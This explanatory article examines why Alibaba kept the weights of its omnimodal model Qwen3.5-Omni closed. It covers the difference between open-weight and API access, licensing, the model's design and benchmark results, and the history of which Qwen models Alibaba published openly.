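# Why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni

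## What does a company give away when it publishes a model's weights?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group. The first Qwen model came out in 2023, and Alibaba has since let anyone download many of its successors for free. On 30 March 2026 it released Qwen3.5-Omni, an omnimodal model, which handles text, images, audio and video together and answers in text or speech. Alibaba had published the weights of the two earlier Omni generations, so outsiders could run those models on their own machines. This time it did not publish the weights and offered the model only through its chat site and a paid interface for developers.

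Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud computing arm (China Daily, *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025), rents out computing power and sells the use of AI models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls it China's leading cloud provider. The Qwen team's researchers and engineers build the models. By September 2026, the team's language-model group belonged to a business group named Alibaba Token Hub, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*, 2026).

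### The file itself

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the program and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as learned parameters that sit on top of the model's architecture and produce an output from a given input. The weights contain most of what the developer paid for in training.

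Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which the Qwen team released in February 2026, gives an idea of the scale. It has 397 billion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, put the download at 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes (sixteen bits) per parameter.

The second figure in the name, A17B, means that 17 billion parameters are active at any one time. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), which uses only part of the network for each token. A token is the unit a model processes, which can be a word, a piece of a word, or a small portion of an image or recording. Each expert layer contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts. For every token, the layer selects ten of them and adds an eleventh that is always on. The computer therefore does arithmetic with about 4% of the weights at each step, so the model needs much less computation than its size suggests. The computer still has to store all the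 weights, because the next token may need different experts. Qwen's sample commands for running the model spread it over eight GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing.

### Chat site, API, download

A company can let people use a model without giving them this file. The simplest way is a chat site such as Alibaba's Qwen Chat, where a visitor types a question in a browser and reads the reply. The visitor needs no equipment or technical knowledge, but Alibaba chooses which models and tools are available and can change them at any time.

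An API, or application programming interface, gives customers more freedom. Their own software sends requests to a model on the owner's servers and gets answers back, so they can build the model into a product. Alibaba Cloud's API platform is Model Studio, long known in China as Bailian. (Alibaba has since put its platform brands under two new names, QwenCloud abroad and Qianwen AI Platform in mainland China, according to *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*, part of the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to such services.) Alibaba Cloud's *What is Model Studio* presents not having to manage servers as the main attraction. Activating the platform is free, and customers pay for what they use.

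Customers pay by the token, at a higher price for what the model writes than for what they send. In February, Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026) gave starting prices of $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for Qwen-Plus, its mid-range model. At those rates, a firm that sends ten million tokens of customer emails and gets back two million tokens of draft replies pays $6.40. That is a small amount, but the firm pays again for each batch, at prices Alibaba sets.

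API customers can even fine-tune some models, which means training them further on their own examples to suit a particular job. Alibaba Cloud's *Training and deployment pricing* gives the fee as the number of tokens in the training data, times the number of passes through the data, times a unit price. So both an API and a download can allow fine-tuning, but a model tuned through Alibaba's API runs on Alibaba's platform, and the customer has to deploy it there before using it.

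The owner of an API also controls which model a name refers to. On 30 June 2025, Alibaba Cloud moved Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo to its newer Qwen3 generation, as it announced in *Update of Qwen-Plus/Turbo*. An unchanged program that called Qwen-Plus in June and again in July got answers from two different models. Alibaba described the new models as much better, and they may well have been, but a developer who has spent weeks testing prompts against one model may not want to switch.

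Dated snapshots are a partial remedy. A developer could request qwen-max-2025-01-25, for instance, and avoid such surprises for a while. But Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models* listed that snapshot for removal on 13 May 2026, less than sixteen months after the date in its name. A second announcement, the *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models*, set 13 July 2026 as the removal date for qwen-max, qwen-turbo and four others. Alibaba Cloud warned that software still calling them after that date would get no results. It recommended newer Qwen models and told customers to adjust their settings and test everything again. Alibaba Cloud has an ordinary reason to retire old models, since running them takes expensive chips. But an API customer can keep a given model only for as long as its owner runs it.

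When a model's weights are downloadable, users can have their own copy of the file. The two main places to download Qwen weights are Hugging Face, an American site where developers worldwide publish models, and ModelScope, Alibaba Cloud's equivalent, which China Daily calls China's largest open-source AI community platform. A model whose weights anyone may download is called open-weight. With a closed, or proprietary, model, the owner keeps the weights and people can use the model only through the owner's services.

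Someone who has the weights can run the model without an internet connection and keep private documents on the premises. API customers send their documents to Alibaba Cloud, which promises never to train on them, but customers can't verify this. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model and keep the result. Researchers can measure how the numbers at each layer respond to a given input, which they can't do from the replies alone. The file also stays the same until its holder changes it, which matters to anyone who needs to repeat an experiment or certify a product.

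The user can also compress the model. Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, offers versions of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B that range from 94.2 to 462 gigabytes, according to Willison. The smallest stores each weight in about two bits on average, instead of sixteen. The model loses some accuracy when its weights are rounded that coarsely, but it can then run on a single workstation with a lot of memory instead of a rack server. A model made by compressing, fine-tuning or merging published weights is called a derivative model. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, as eWeek reported in *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026).

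Most people do not own eight data-centre GPUs. They benefit from open weights indirectly, because other companies can also download the file and sell access to it through their own APIs. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about a still larger Qwen model, predicts that the benefit will come largely from this competition, which pushes prices down. Competition also lets customers choose a host that keeps none of their data. It is probably how the original developer loses the most money by publishing the weights, since the developer can still charge for the model but is no longer the only seller.

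### What stays behind

Alibaba and much of the press call such releases "open source". In the China Daily article, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that the Qwen family had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing". The Open Source Initiative uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release all the training data, but it must describe what it withholds. The organisation explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that requiring full release would exclude fields like medicine, where the law often forbids sharing the data.

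Few well-known models meet the definition. When volunteers tested it, OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit laboratories, met it, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although people can download the weights of both.

Most Qwen releases, like Llama, include the weights but not everything needed to rebuild the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B* entry from April 2025 assesses one of them, a reasoning model. Alibaba had published the weights under an open-source licence and documented the code fairly well. It had not specified the training data for the base model or the finished one, and the assessors found only sparse source code, with some examples for fine-tuning. Meinhardt and colleagues list the weights, architecture and code of the later Qwen3 family as open, but do not list the training data. They also note that releasing every component is uncommon across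 the industry. A person who downloads a Qwen model can therefore use and alter it but cannot recreate it from scratch, and Alibaba keeps the knowledge of how to build the next one.

### The licence

People who download a model's weights also need permission to use them, which a licence can grant. Alibaba has released many of its open models under Apache 2.0, a 2004 licence written for ordinary software. Its text, which SPDX reproduces in *Apache License 2.0*, gives every recipient a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the work. Recipients may sell what they make, and they may keep their modified versions private or distribute them on different terms. The licensor also licenses any patents that the work necessarily uses, but a recipient who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence.

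The conditions are light. Anyone who redistributes the work has to include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and leave existing copyright notices in place. They get no warranty, and they can use the licensor's trademarks only to say where the work came from.

The main concern for a company considering publication is that the Apache 2.0 licence is "irrevocable". If Alibaba deleted Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from Hugging Face, everybody who already had a copy could go on using it, selling it and giving it to others. Whether copyright covers weights at all is an open legal question, on which the Open Source Initiative takes no position. If it does not, the owner has even less control over a published file. The licence covers only the work it comes with and does not oblige a company to publish the next version, so Alibaba could release the weights of two generations of Omni models and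 withhold those of the third without breaching it.

A company can also publish weights under a stricter licence. Alibaba wrote its own for Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. According to eWeek, a business that sells the model as a service, or sells an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. Companies that use the model internally are exempt. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* compares this to a freemium product, which is free for most people and paid for by the few who earn serious money from it. Under Apache 2.0, even the firms most likely to compete with Alibaba Cloud for customers pay nothing.

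### One model, free and for sale

A company can publish a model's weights and still sell the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B weights are on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, while Model Studio sells a version called Qwen3.5-Plus, as The Decoder noted in *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race*. Willison at first described them as two models, one open and one proprietary, but then quoted Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, who explained that Plus was the 397B model behind an API, with extras.

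On the model page, Qwen lists these extras as a longer default context, built-in tools and "adaptive tool use". The context length, which is how much material a model can work with at once, is one million tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus and 262,144 for the download. Lin said the tools include web search and a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs it has written.

These extras are useful, but they improve the service more than the model. On the same page, Qwen explains how to extend the downloadable model's context window to about a million tokens by changing a few lines in a settings file, and warns that this may make the model worse on shorter texts. A competent team can connect its own search tool. Willison gave both versions his usual informal test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and the pictures were about equally good. One drawing from each is weak evidence, but the result is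 what we would expect if the weights are the same.

So Qwen3.5-Plus customers pay mainly to avoid running the servers, and they give up some assurance that the model will stay available. CloudBase, a separate cloud platform that also offered Qwen3.5-Plus, announced in its *Notice on the Offline of Qwen3.5 Series Models* that it would drop the model on 8 September 2026, less than seven months after its release. It advised users to switch to another model, Hy3. People who had downloaded the 397B file could keep using it.

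Alibaba also benefits from free copies because they can advertise its paid service, Model Studio. At the top of the model page, the Qwen team directs anyone who would rather not maintain their own infrastructure to Model Studio, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF* page, which offers the compressed versions, repeats the notice word for word. Meinhardt and colleagues call this indirect monetisation, in which Chinese developers, like Western ones, give models away in the hope that some users will move on to paid products. In December 2025, they thought it was still unclear how much money developers could make this way.

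## What is Qwen3.5-Omni, and how did Alibaba release it?

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni the month after Qwen3.5-Plus. It belongs to the same generation of models but can also process audio and produce speech. Unlike Qwen3.5-Plus, it has no counterpart that anyone can download for free.

In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, the model built a working game of Snake from a spoken description and a video clip, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*. In another, it noted every speaker, cut and sound in a three-minute documentary about lions. In a third, it listed the violent scenes in video games in a table with times and risk levels. Alibaba chose these demonstrations, so they probably show the model's better results, but they give a fair idea of what the company was promoting.

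In April 2026 the Qwen team published a technical report on the model. It describes the design and training in some detail but gives much less information about the model's size.

### The Thinker and the Talker

A developer can build a voice assistant from three separate models. The first transcribes what the user says, the second writes a reply and the third reads it aloud. This works, but every hand-off takes time, and a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice and any other sounds in the room.

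Qwen3.5-Omni is a single model with two parts, the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker takes in text, images, sound and video and writes a reply as text, which the Talker turns into speech. The Talker also receives the numbers the Thinker computed internally while writing the text, which should help it choose a suitable tone. It speaks while the Thinker is still writing, so the user doesn't have to wait for the full reply.

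Both parts are mixtures of experts, like Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and both use "hybrid attention". Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the model's processing of the current one. Standard attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling a recording's length roughly quadruples this work. Hybrid attention keeps the standard method in some layers and uses one in the rest for which the work only doubles.

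Long recordings need this saving. Qwen3.5-Omni converts sound into 6.25 tokens per second, so a ten-hour recording takes 225,000 tokens. That fits in the model's context window of 262,144 tokens (Alibaba announced it as "256,000"), with some room left for the question and the answer.

Video fills the context window much faster than audio. Alibaba puts the limit at a little over 400 seconds (about seven minutes) of 720p video, even at only one frame per second. That is roughly 650 tokens per second, about a hundred times as many as for audio.

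The model also needs to track when events happen to produce a table of violent scenes with times. An earlier method encoded the time in each token's position number. In long videos, these numbers became very large and widely spaced, and the model could not track the timing reliably. The Qwen team now writes the time in seconds as text before each piece of video. For audio, it inserts these timestamps at random intervals. The timestamps take up some of the context window, but they help the model identify times more accurately.

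### Training

To build Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen team took the language model and the vision encoder (the component that converts images into a form the language model can use) from Qwen3.5 and added an audio encoder. It first froze the language model and trained only the encoders. It then trained everything together on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly half of them audio, and finished by training on longer recordings and videos.

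The team trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, which would take over 11,000 years to play. At 6.25 tokens per second, 100 million hours of sound comes to 2.25 trillion tokens. This roughly matches the team's breakdown of the training data, which lists 1.99 trillion tokens of audio and 0.29 trillion of video with sound.

After this stage, the model still answered spoken questions worse than typed ones. To fix this, the team asked it the same question in both forms, then trained it to answer the spoken version with its answer to the typed one, which was usually better. A further round of training dealt with faults that appeared in long conversations, such as switching language without being asked or drifting out of character.

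The Qwen team says it never specifically trained the model to write code from speech and video, and that this ability emerged as training scaled up. That may be true, but the model was built on a language model that could already program, and outsiders can't search the training data for similar examples.

### ARIA

The Talker has to produce text and audio tokens, which advance at different rates. A number such as 1,250 is short in writing but takes a while to say. The Decoder explains that the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, paired text and audio tokens one to one. When speech and text fall out of sync in a live conversation, the voice may drop words, mispronounce them or garble numbers.

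The Qwen team's solution, ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), interleaves the text and speech tokens in a single sequence. At any point in the sequence, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far may not exceed the ratio for the whole item.

If a sentence has 10 text tokens and 50 speech tokens, the overall ratio is 5 speech tokens per text token. After 3 text tokens, the sequence may contain at most 3 × 5 = 15 speech tokens, and the sixteenth can come only after the fourth text token. In general, if an item has T text tokens and S speech tokens, the sequence can contain at most k × S/T speech tokens after k text tokens.

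The limit is "adaptive" because it depends on each item's ratio of speech tokens to text tokens. If someone reads the same 10 text tokens slowly and needs 80 speech tokens, the ratio is 8 to 1, so up to 24 speech tokens may follow the first 3 text tokens. The rule lets speech fall behind the text but not run ahead of the words the Talker has received.

The rule requires token totals, which the Qwen team can count in a finished training example but which aren't yet known while the model is still speaking. Presumably the model learns the right pace from correctly interleaved examples and keeps to it when it generates a reply.

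Alibaba's results suggest that the speech improved. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct text. On a standard test of speech generation, the rate fell from 1.39% with Qwen3-Omni to 1.26% with Qwen3.5-Omni in English, and from 1.07% to 0.99% in Chinese. These are modest gains on scores that were already good. The new model is also far bigger, so ARIA may account for only part of the improvement. On a harder set of sentences, The Decoder reports a rate of 6.24% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the most capable version, against 8.19% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio and 27.70% for the speech company ElevenLabs.

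### How it compared with Gemini

Alibaba chose Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main rival. The scores below are Alibaba's own, from March 2026.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Speech, music and other sounds | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic | Questions about music | 72.4 | 59.6 |
| VoiceBench | Spoken dialogue | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| Fleurs | Speech recognition in 60 languages (error rate, lower is better) | 6.55% | 7.32% |
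| DailyOmni | Video with sound | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| WorldSense | Video with sound | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| OmniGAIA | Tasks that require tools | 57.2 | 68.9 |

The model was strong on audio, with its largest lead in music and some varieties of Chinese. On one set of Cantonese recordings, its error rate was 1.95%, compared with 13.40% for Gemini.

Alibaba announced that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had set a new state of the art on 215 "subtasks". According to The Decoder's breakdown, 199 of these test either translation (156) or speech recognition (43) in particular languages. The total therefore mostly reflects how many languages the model handles, rather than how many different skills it has. That language coverage is a real achievement, since the model recognises 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects.

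Alibaba also said that the model matched Gemini on video with sound. Qwen led on three of the five such tests in the launch charts. The technical report added three more, and Gemini led on all of them. Overall, Gemini led on five of the eight tests, one of them by less than a point.

A third claim by the Qwen team is that the model had the lowest word error rate in 22 of 29 languages at voice cloning, which means imitating a voice from a short sample. In nine of those 22, the team compared the model only with recordings of human speakers. The model came first in 13 of the 20 languages in which the team compared it with the two commercial rivals it tested, MiniMax and ElevenLabs.

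To a company deciding whether to publish the weights, the text scores may have mattered as much as the audio ones. Learning to hear and speak can make a model worse at other tasks, but Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored almost as well as Alibaba's main text model, Qwen3.5-Plus. It scored 85.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 86.8 for the text model. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 83.9 and the text model scored 85.9.

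Newer models have surpassed all these results. Alibaba now recommends the later Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash to customers who want to analyse audio and video.

### What Alibaba released

On launch day, people could use Qwen3.5-Omni on the Qwen Chat site or through the API on Model Studio, which also offered a live version for spoken conversation. Qwen also put demos on Hugging Face, and the technical report followed. Alibaba released no weights, and so named no licence for them. The Decoder contrasted this with Qwen3-Omni and the Qwen3.5 text models. *Qwen3.5-Omni*, a listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt, described the model as "not open-sourced yet". The Decoder also wrote "yet", so at least some observers thought the weights might still come.

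The API accepted less audio per request than the model could handle. According to the launch version of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* guide, each request could include at most three hours of audio or one hour of video. Three hours of audio makes 67,500 tokens, about a quarter of the context window, so the limit came from the service, perhaps to keep down costs or waiting times. A customer with a ten-hour recording had to cut it into four pieces, but with the weights and enough hardware could have tried processing it all at once.

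The video limit, by contrast, was an hour, about nine times the roughly 400 seconds that fit at 720p, so a customer has to give up some detail to use the full hour. For a quick and cheap review of a long video, Alibaba Cloud recommended a maximum of 230,400 pixels per frame, a quarter of the pixels in a 720p image. The service presumably processes fewer frames as well.

It is unclear how many versions of Qwen3.5-Omni Alibaba released. The Decoder listed three at launch: Plus, Flash and Light. The technical report has results for only Plus and Flash, and in November 2026 Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview* recommended those two and did not mention Light. Light's name suggests a smaller model, which would have been the easiest to run at home, but Alibaba did not publish its weights either.

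### The files on Hugging Face

The demos caused confusion because they were on Hugging Face, where people go to download Qwen models. One is called "Qwen3.5-Omni-Offline-Demo". Alibaba uses "offline" to mean that the user uploads a recording instead of talking to the model live, but the name sounds as if the model runs without an internet connection.

The files on Qwen's demo page are too small to contain the model. They consist of a 48.6-kilobyte program and three tiny text files, 50.4 kilobytes in all, while the download of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is 807 gigabytes. The demo is a web page with an upload button, and the model itself almost certainly runs on Alibaba's servers. The first discussion a visitor opened on Qwen's page was titled "About using this model locally".

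Some early guides added to the confusion. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Is Here*, first published on the blog of the API-testing company Apidog, Wanda told developers that they could download the weights from Hugging Face and ModelScope. The guide also described Plus as a 30-billion-parameter model that needed at least 40 gigabytes of video memory. Those figures can't be right for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, since even 200 billion weights compressed to two bits each would take up 50 gigabytes.

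Wanda seems to have confused the new model with Qwen3-Omni, which does have 30 billion parameters and downloadable weights. The guide also states that Qwen3.5-Omni leads on 32 of 36 audio and video benchmarks, which is what Alibaba had claimed for Qwen3-Omni. The mistake is understandable, but a developer who relied on it to plan a product would have looked for weights that Alibaba had never uploaded.

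### What remains undisclosed

The Qwen3.5-Omni technical report says that the model "scales to hundreds of billions of parameters". It does not give exact totals for Plus or Flash, the number of parameters active for each token, or the split between the Thinker and the Talker. Without these numbers, outsiders can't work out what hardware the model needs or what it costs Alibaba to run.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus may well have a Thinker of about 397 billion parameters. The Qwen team compares its text scores with those of Qwen3.5-Plus, which Qwen describes as the hosted version of its 397-billion-parameter model, and says that the Omni model keeps up with Qwen models of the same scale. This is a guess, because the comparison would also make sense if the two models were only roughly similar in size. Flash is probably a good deal smaller, as it scored 79.9 on MMLU-Pro, six points below Plus.

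The Qwen team says it trained the model on 100 million hours of recordings but doesn't say where it got them, so readers can learn the training method but can't reproduce the training. Other researchers can still test the finished model through the API.

### Whether the weights ever appeared

By early December 2026, more than eight months after the launch, Alibaba had not published the weights of any version of Qwen3.5-Omni. *Qwen3.5-Omni Flash*, an entry in LLM Reference's catalogue of AI models last refreshed in October, lists Flash as proprietary and its weights as "Not released". On 3 December, the Chinese edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* guide still listed Plus and Flash as hosted services in Beijing and Singapore.

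In November, Alibaba Cloud's overview of its omnimodal models still opened with advice for GPT and Gemini users under the heading "Migrate from closed-source models". Qwen3.5-Omni, which appears further down the page, is also closed.

Alibaba now recommends Qwen3.5-Omni mainly for spoken replies to uploaded files, because Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answers only in text.

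## How open had Qwen models been before March 2026?

Alibaba had published the weights of most Qwen models before it released Qwen3.5-Omni, but not all. It usually released the weights of small and medium-sized models and sold its top text model only as a service. It had also withheld the weights of some versions of the earlier Omni models.

### The first open models

The first Qwen model was closed. The Decoder reported that Alibaba launched it in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name that "Qwen" comes from, to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4.

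That August, Alibaba Cloud published the weights of two smaller versions, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, with 7 billion parameters each. According to TechNode (2023), no other Chinese tech giant had yet done this. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, said it wanted to "enable more developers to reap the benefits of generative AI". Researchers and most businesses could use the models for free, but companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed a separate licence. The limit probably affected few companies besides Alibaba's largest rivals. Three years later, Alibaba set a similar limit for Qwen3.8-Max, based on revenue instead of users.

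The number of open models grew quickly. At Alibaba Cloud's Apsara conference in September 2024, Alibaba announced more than 100 models in the Qwen2.5 family (Alibaba, 2024). Many were variants of one another: a base version trained only to continue text, an instruct version trained further to follow instructions, and compressed copies. But the family still covered text, images, audio, programming and mathematics.

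On 28 April 2025, Alibaba released eight open Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that Alibaba said all its Qwen3 models were open source. But Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* also lists two commercial Qwen3 models, Plus and Turbo, under 28 April. Alibaba Cloud did not disclose their sizes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were hosted copies of the open models. In September, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max without its weights, which made it clear that not all Qwen3 models were open.

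### The closed Max models

Max is Alibaba's name for its top text model. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs*, a price list from October 2025, includes Max versions dating back to April 2024. The list separates "commercial" from "open source" models, but the "commercial" heading alone doesn't show that a model's weights were withheld. A commercial model can be a hosted copy of an open one, as Qwen3.5-Plus later was. For Max, DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that the weights are not available.

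Alibaba often released a closed Max model alongside open ones. It upgraded Qwen-Max at the conference where it announced the Qwen2.5 family. On 27 January 2025, it added the closed Qwen2.5-Max to Model Studio together with open models for images and for very long texts. Alibaba Cloud said Qwen2.5-Max ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers.

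Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. For short requests, international customers paid $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, respectively three and five times the starting prices of Qwen-Plus.

Users of Qwen3-Max did not necessarily get a better model than the ones they could download. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Qwen3-Max scored just behind the open Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model about a quarter of its size. In February, Alibaba (2026) said that the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched Qwen3-Max. On 1 April, two days after the release of Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba Cloud still called Qwen3-Max its "most capable" model, but on the same page it described the text performance of Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted 397B model, as comparable.

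### The open Omni models

Alibaba seems to have sold an Omni model before it released one for free. Its price list includes a commercial model, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which is built on Qwen2.5 and whose earliest version is dated 19 January 2025. On 26 March 2025, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for anyone to download. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and Alibaba Cloud promoted it for use on phones and laptops. Alibaba called the model open-source in its announcement but didn't name a licence.

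Turbo and the 7B model may have been closely related. One version of Turbo carries the date of the 7B release, and both models accept up to 30,720 tokens of input. Alibaba Cloud also offered the 7B model through its API, but charged more for it than for Turbo. In Singapore, a million tokens of speech cost $13.51 from the 7B model and $8.89 from Turbo.

Qwen3-Omni came out on 22 September 2025, according to the model's download page (Qwen, 2025). At least one press report dates it to April, probably confusing it with the Qwen3 text models. The Qwen team published three versions under Apache 2.0, each with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The Instruct version answers in text or speech. The Thinking version works through a problem step by step before answering, and answers only in text. The Captioner writes detailed descriptions of recordings.

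The Instruct download was 70.5 gigabytes, which Willison thought fairly accessible for people with expensive home computers. The download of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is more than eleven times as large. Willison also noted that Qwen3-TTS-Flash, a model released at about the same time that reads text aloud, was available only through the API.

### The Flash versions of Qwen3-Omni

The Qwen team had also built two versions of Qwen3-Omni that it left out of the open release, Flash-Instruct and Flash-Thinking. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes them as "in-house" models with extra features, including support for various dialects, and lists their scores next to those of the open versions. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Omni-Flash through Model Studio.

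At first, Flash was only slightly better than the open models. Flash-Instruct beat the open Instruct model on all eleven text tests in the report, but never by more than 1.4 points, and it did worse on all four tests of speech translation. On the spoken-dialogue test VoiceBench, Flash scored 89.5 points, a tenth of a point behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the Thinking model that people could download scored 88.8. The Qwen team credits the 89.5 to "Qwen3-Omni-Thinking", though it was Flash's score. The choice of voices differed more noticeably, with three in the open model and 17 in Flash.

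The gap widened in December 2025, when Alibaba upgraded Flash without releasing a new open version. In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Omni-Flash-2025-12-01*, the Qwen team reports that the upgrade scored 9.3 points higher than the first Flash on a programming test, 5.6 higher on logic puzzles and 3.2 higher on VoiceBench. The upgraded model offered 49 voices.

Some developers did not realise that the upgrade was closed. Several people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, followed a link from the announcement to Hugging Face and found only the models from September. One noticed that the demo there called Alibaba's API instead of running on Hugging Face's computers. "Looks to be API only. Bummer," a commenter wrote. Others argued about whether the new Flash had 30 billion parameters or closer to 235 billion, but they had no way to check.

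### Qwen3.5

On 16 February 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and said it expected to open more Qwen3.5 models in the coming weeks. By early March, it had published eight models, with between 0.8 billion and 397 billion parameters, all under Apache 2.0, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. The smaller ones, including one with 9 billion parameters, can run on consumer laptops.

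Developers couldn't tell from the name "Flash" whether a model's weights were available. Qwen3.5-Flash was a hosted version of the open 35-billion-parameter model, with extra features, whereas Qwen3-Omni-Flash was a separate model that nobody could download.

The eight open models take in text, images and video, but not sound. Qwen3.5-Omni started from the Qwen3.5 language model and vision encoder, so Alibaba had probably already published weights closely related to a large part of it. Outsiders still lacked the audio encoder, the Talker and the results of the additional training.

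| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen | Closed |
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat | Open; the largest companies needed a separate licence |
| April 2024 | Qwen-Max (earliest version in the 2025 price list) | Closed |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 family | Open |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Closed |
| March 2025 | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Open |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, eight models | Open |
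| September 2025 | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, three versions | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-Omni-Flash | Closed |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Omni-Flash upgrade | Closed |
| February to March 2026 | Qwen3.5, eight models | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| 30 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | Closed |

### How widely developers used Qwen

Alibaba counted 40 million downloads of Qwen models by September 2024. Alibaba Cloud put the total at over 300 million when it launched Qwen3 in April 2025, and Alibaba (2025) reported over 600 million at the Apsara conference that September. In January 2026, the Qwen team reported a total of 700 million in a Xinhua article that China Daily carried.

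The last two figures measure different things, so they aren't evidence that growth slowed sharply. The September figure combines Qwen with Wan, Alibaba's family of video-generation models, and probably includes downloads from ModelScope, as the 2024 figure did. The January figure covers only Qwen on Hugging Face.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a more consistent series. It counts Hugging Face downloads of only language models and removes suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025. By its count, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads in September 2025, when it overtook Meta's Llama, and 942.1 million in March 2026. Qwen gained 153.6 million in February alone, more than twice as many as the next eight developers combined. Without February's downloads, the March total would be about 790 million, which fits well with the Qwen team's figure of 700 million in January.

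Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a model every night can add about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads the model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Longpre and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) by using Hugging Face's internal records, which exclude duplicates.

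Small models also account for most downloads. By 23 May 2026, people had downloaded the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 108 million times and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B only 3.8 million times, though the larger model had been out for just three months. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, the Chinese company DeepSeek had the most downloads, with 47%. Alibaba could thus have kept its largest models closed without losing much of its overall lead in downloads.

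Alibaba's count of derivative models rose from 50,000 in September 2024 to more than 100,000 in April 2025, about 170,000 in September 2025 and more than 180,000 in January 2026. An August article by Fortune (2026) gives a later figure of more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand use a stricter count, which excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only convert a model for use on home computers. They still found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024.

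### What Alibaba had promised

In July 2025, Ye Jieping said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing". This presumably meant that Alibaba had open models of every size and for every kind of input, which was a fair description of the range. Developers could download models small enough for a phone or large enough to need a server, and could choose among models for text, images, sound and video. If the statement meant that every Qwen model was open, it was false, because the Max models were closed.

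Alibaba went on using the phrase. In November, the World Internet Conference (2025), which Alibaba helped to found, published a profile of Qwen. Alibaba Cloud appears to have written the profile, since the text uses "we" for Qwen's developers. It calls "full-scale, full-modality" openness a strategy and credits it with reshaping global collaboration on large models.

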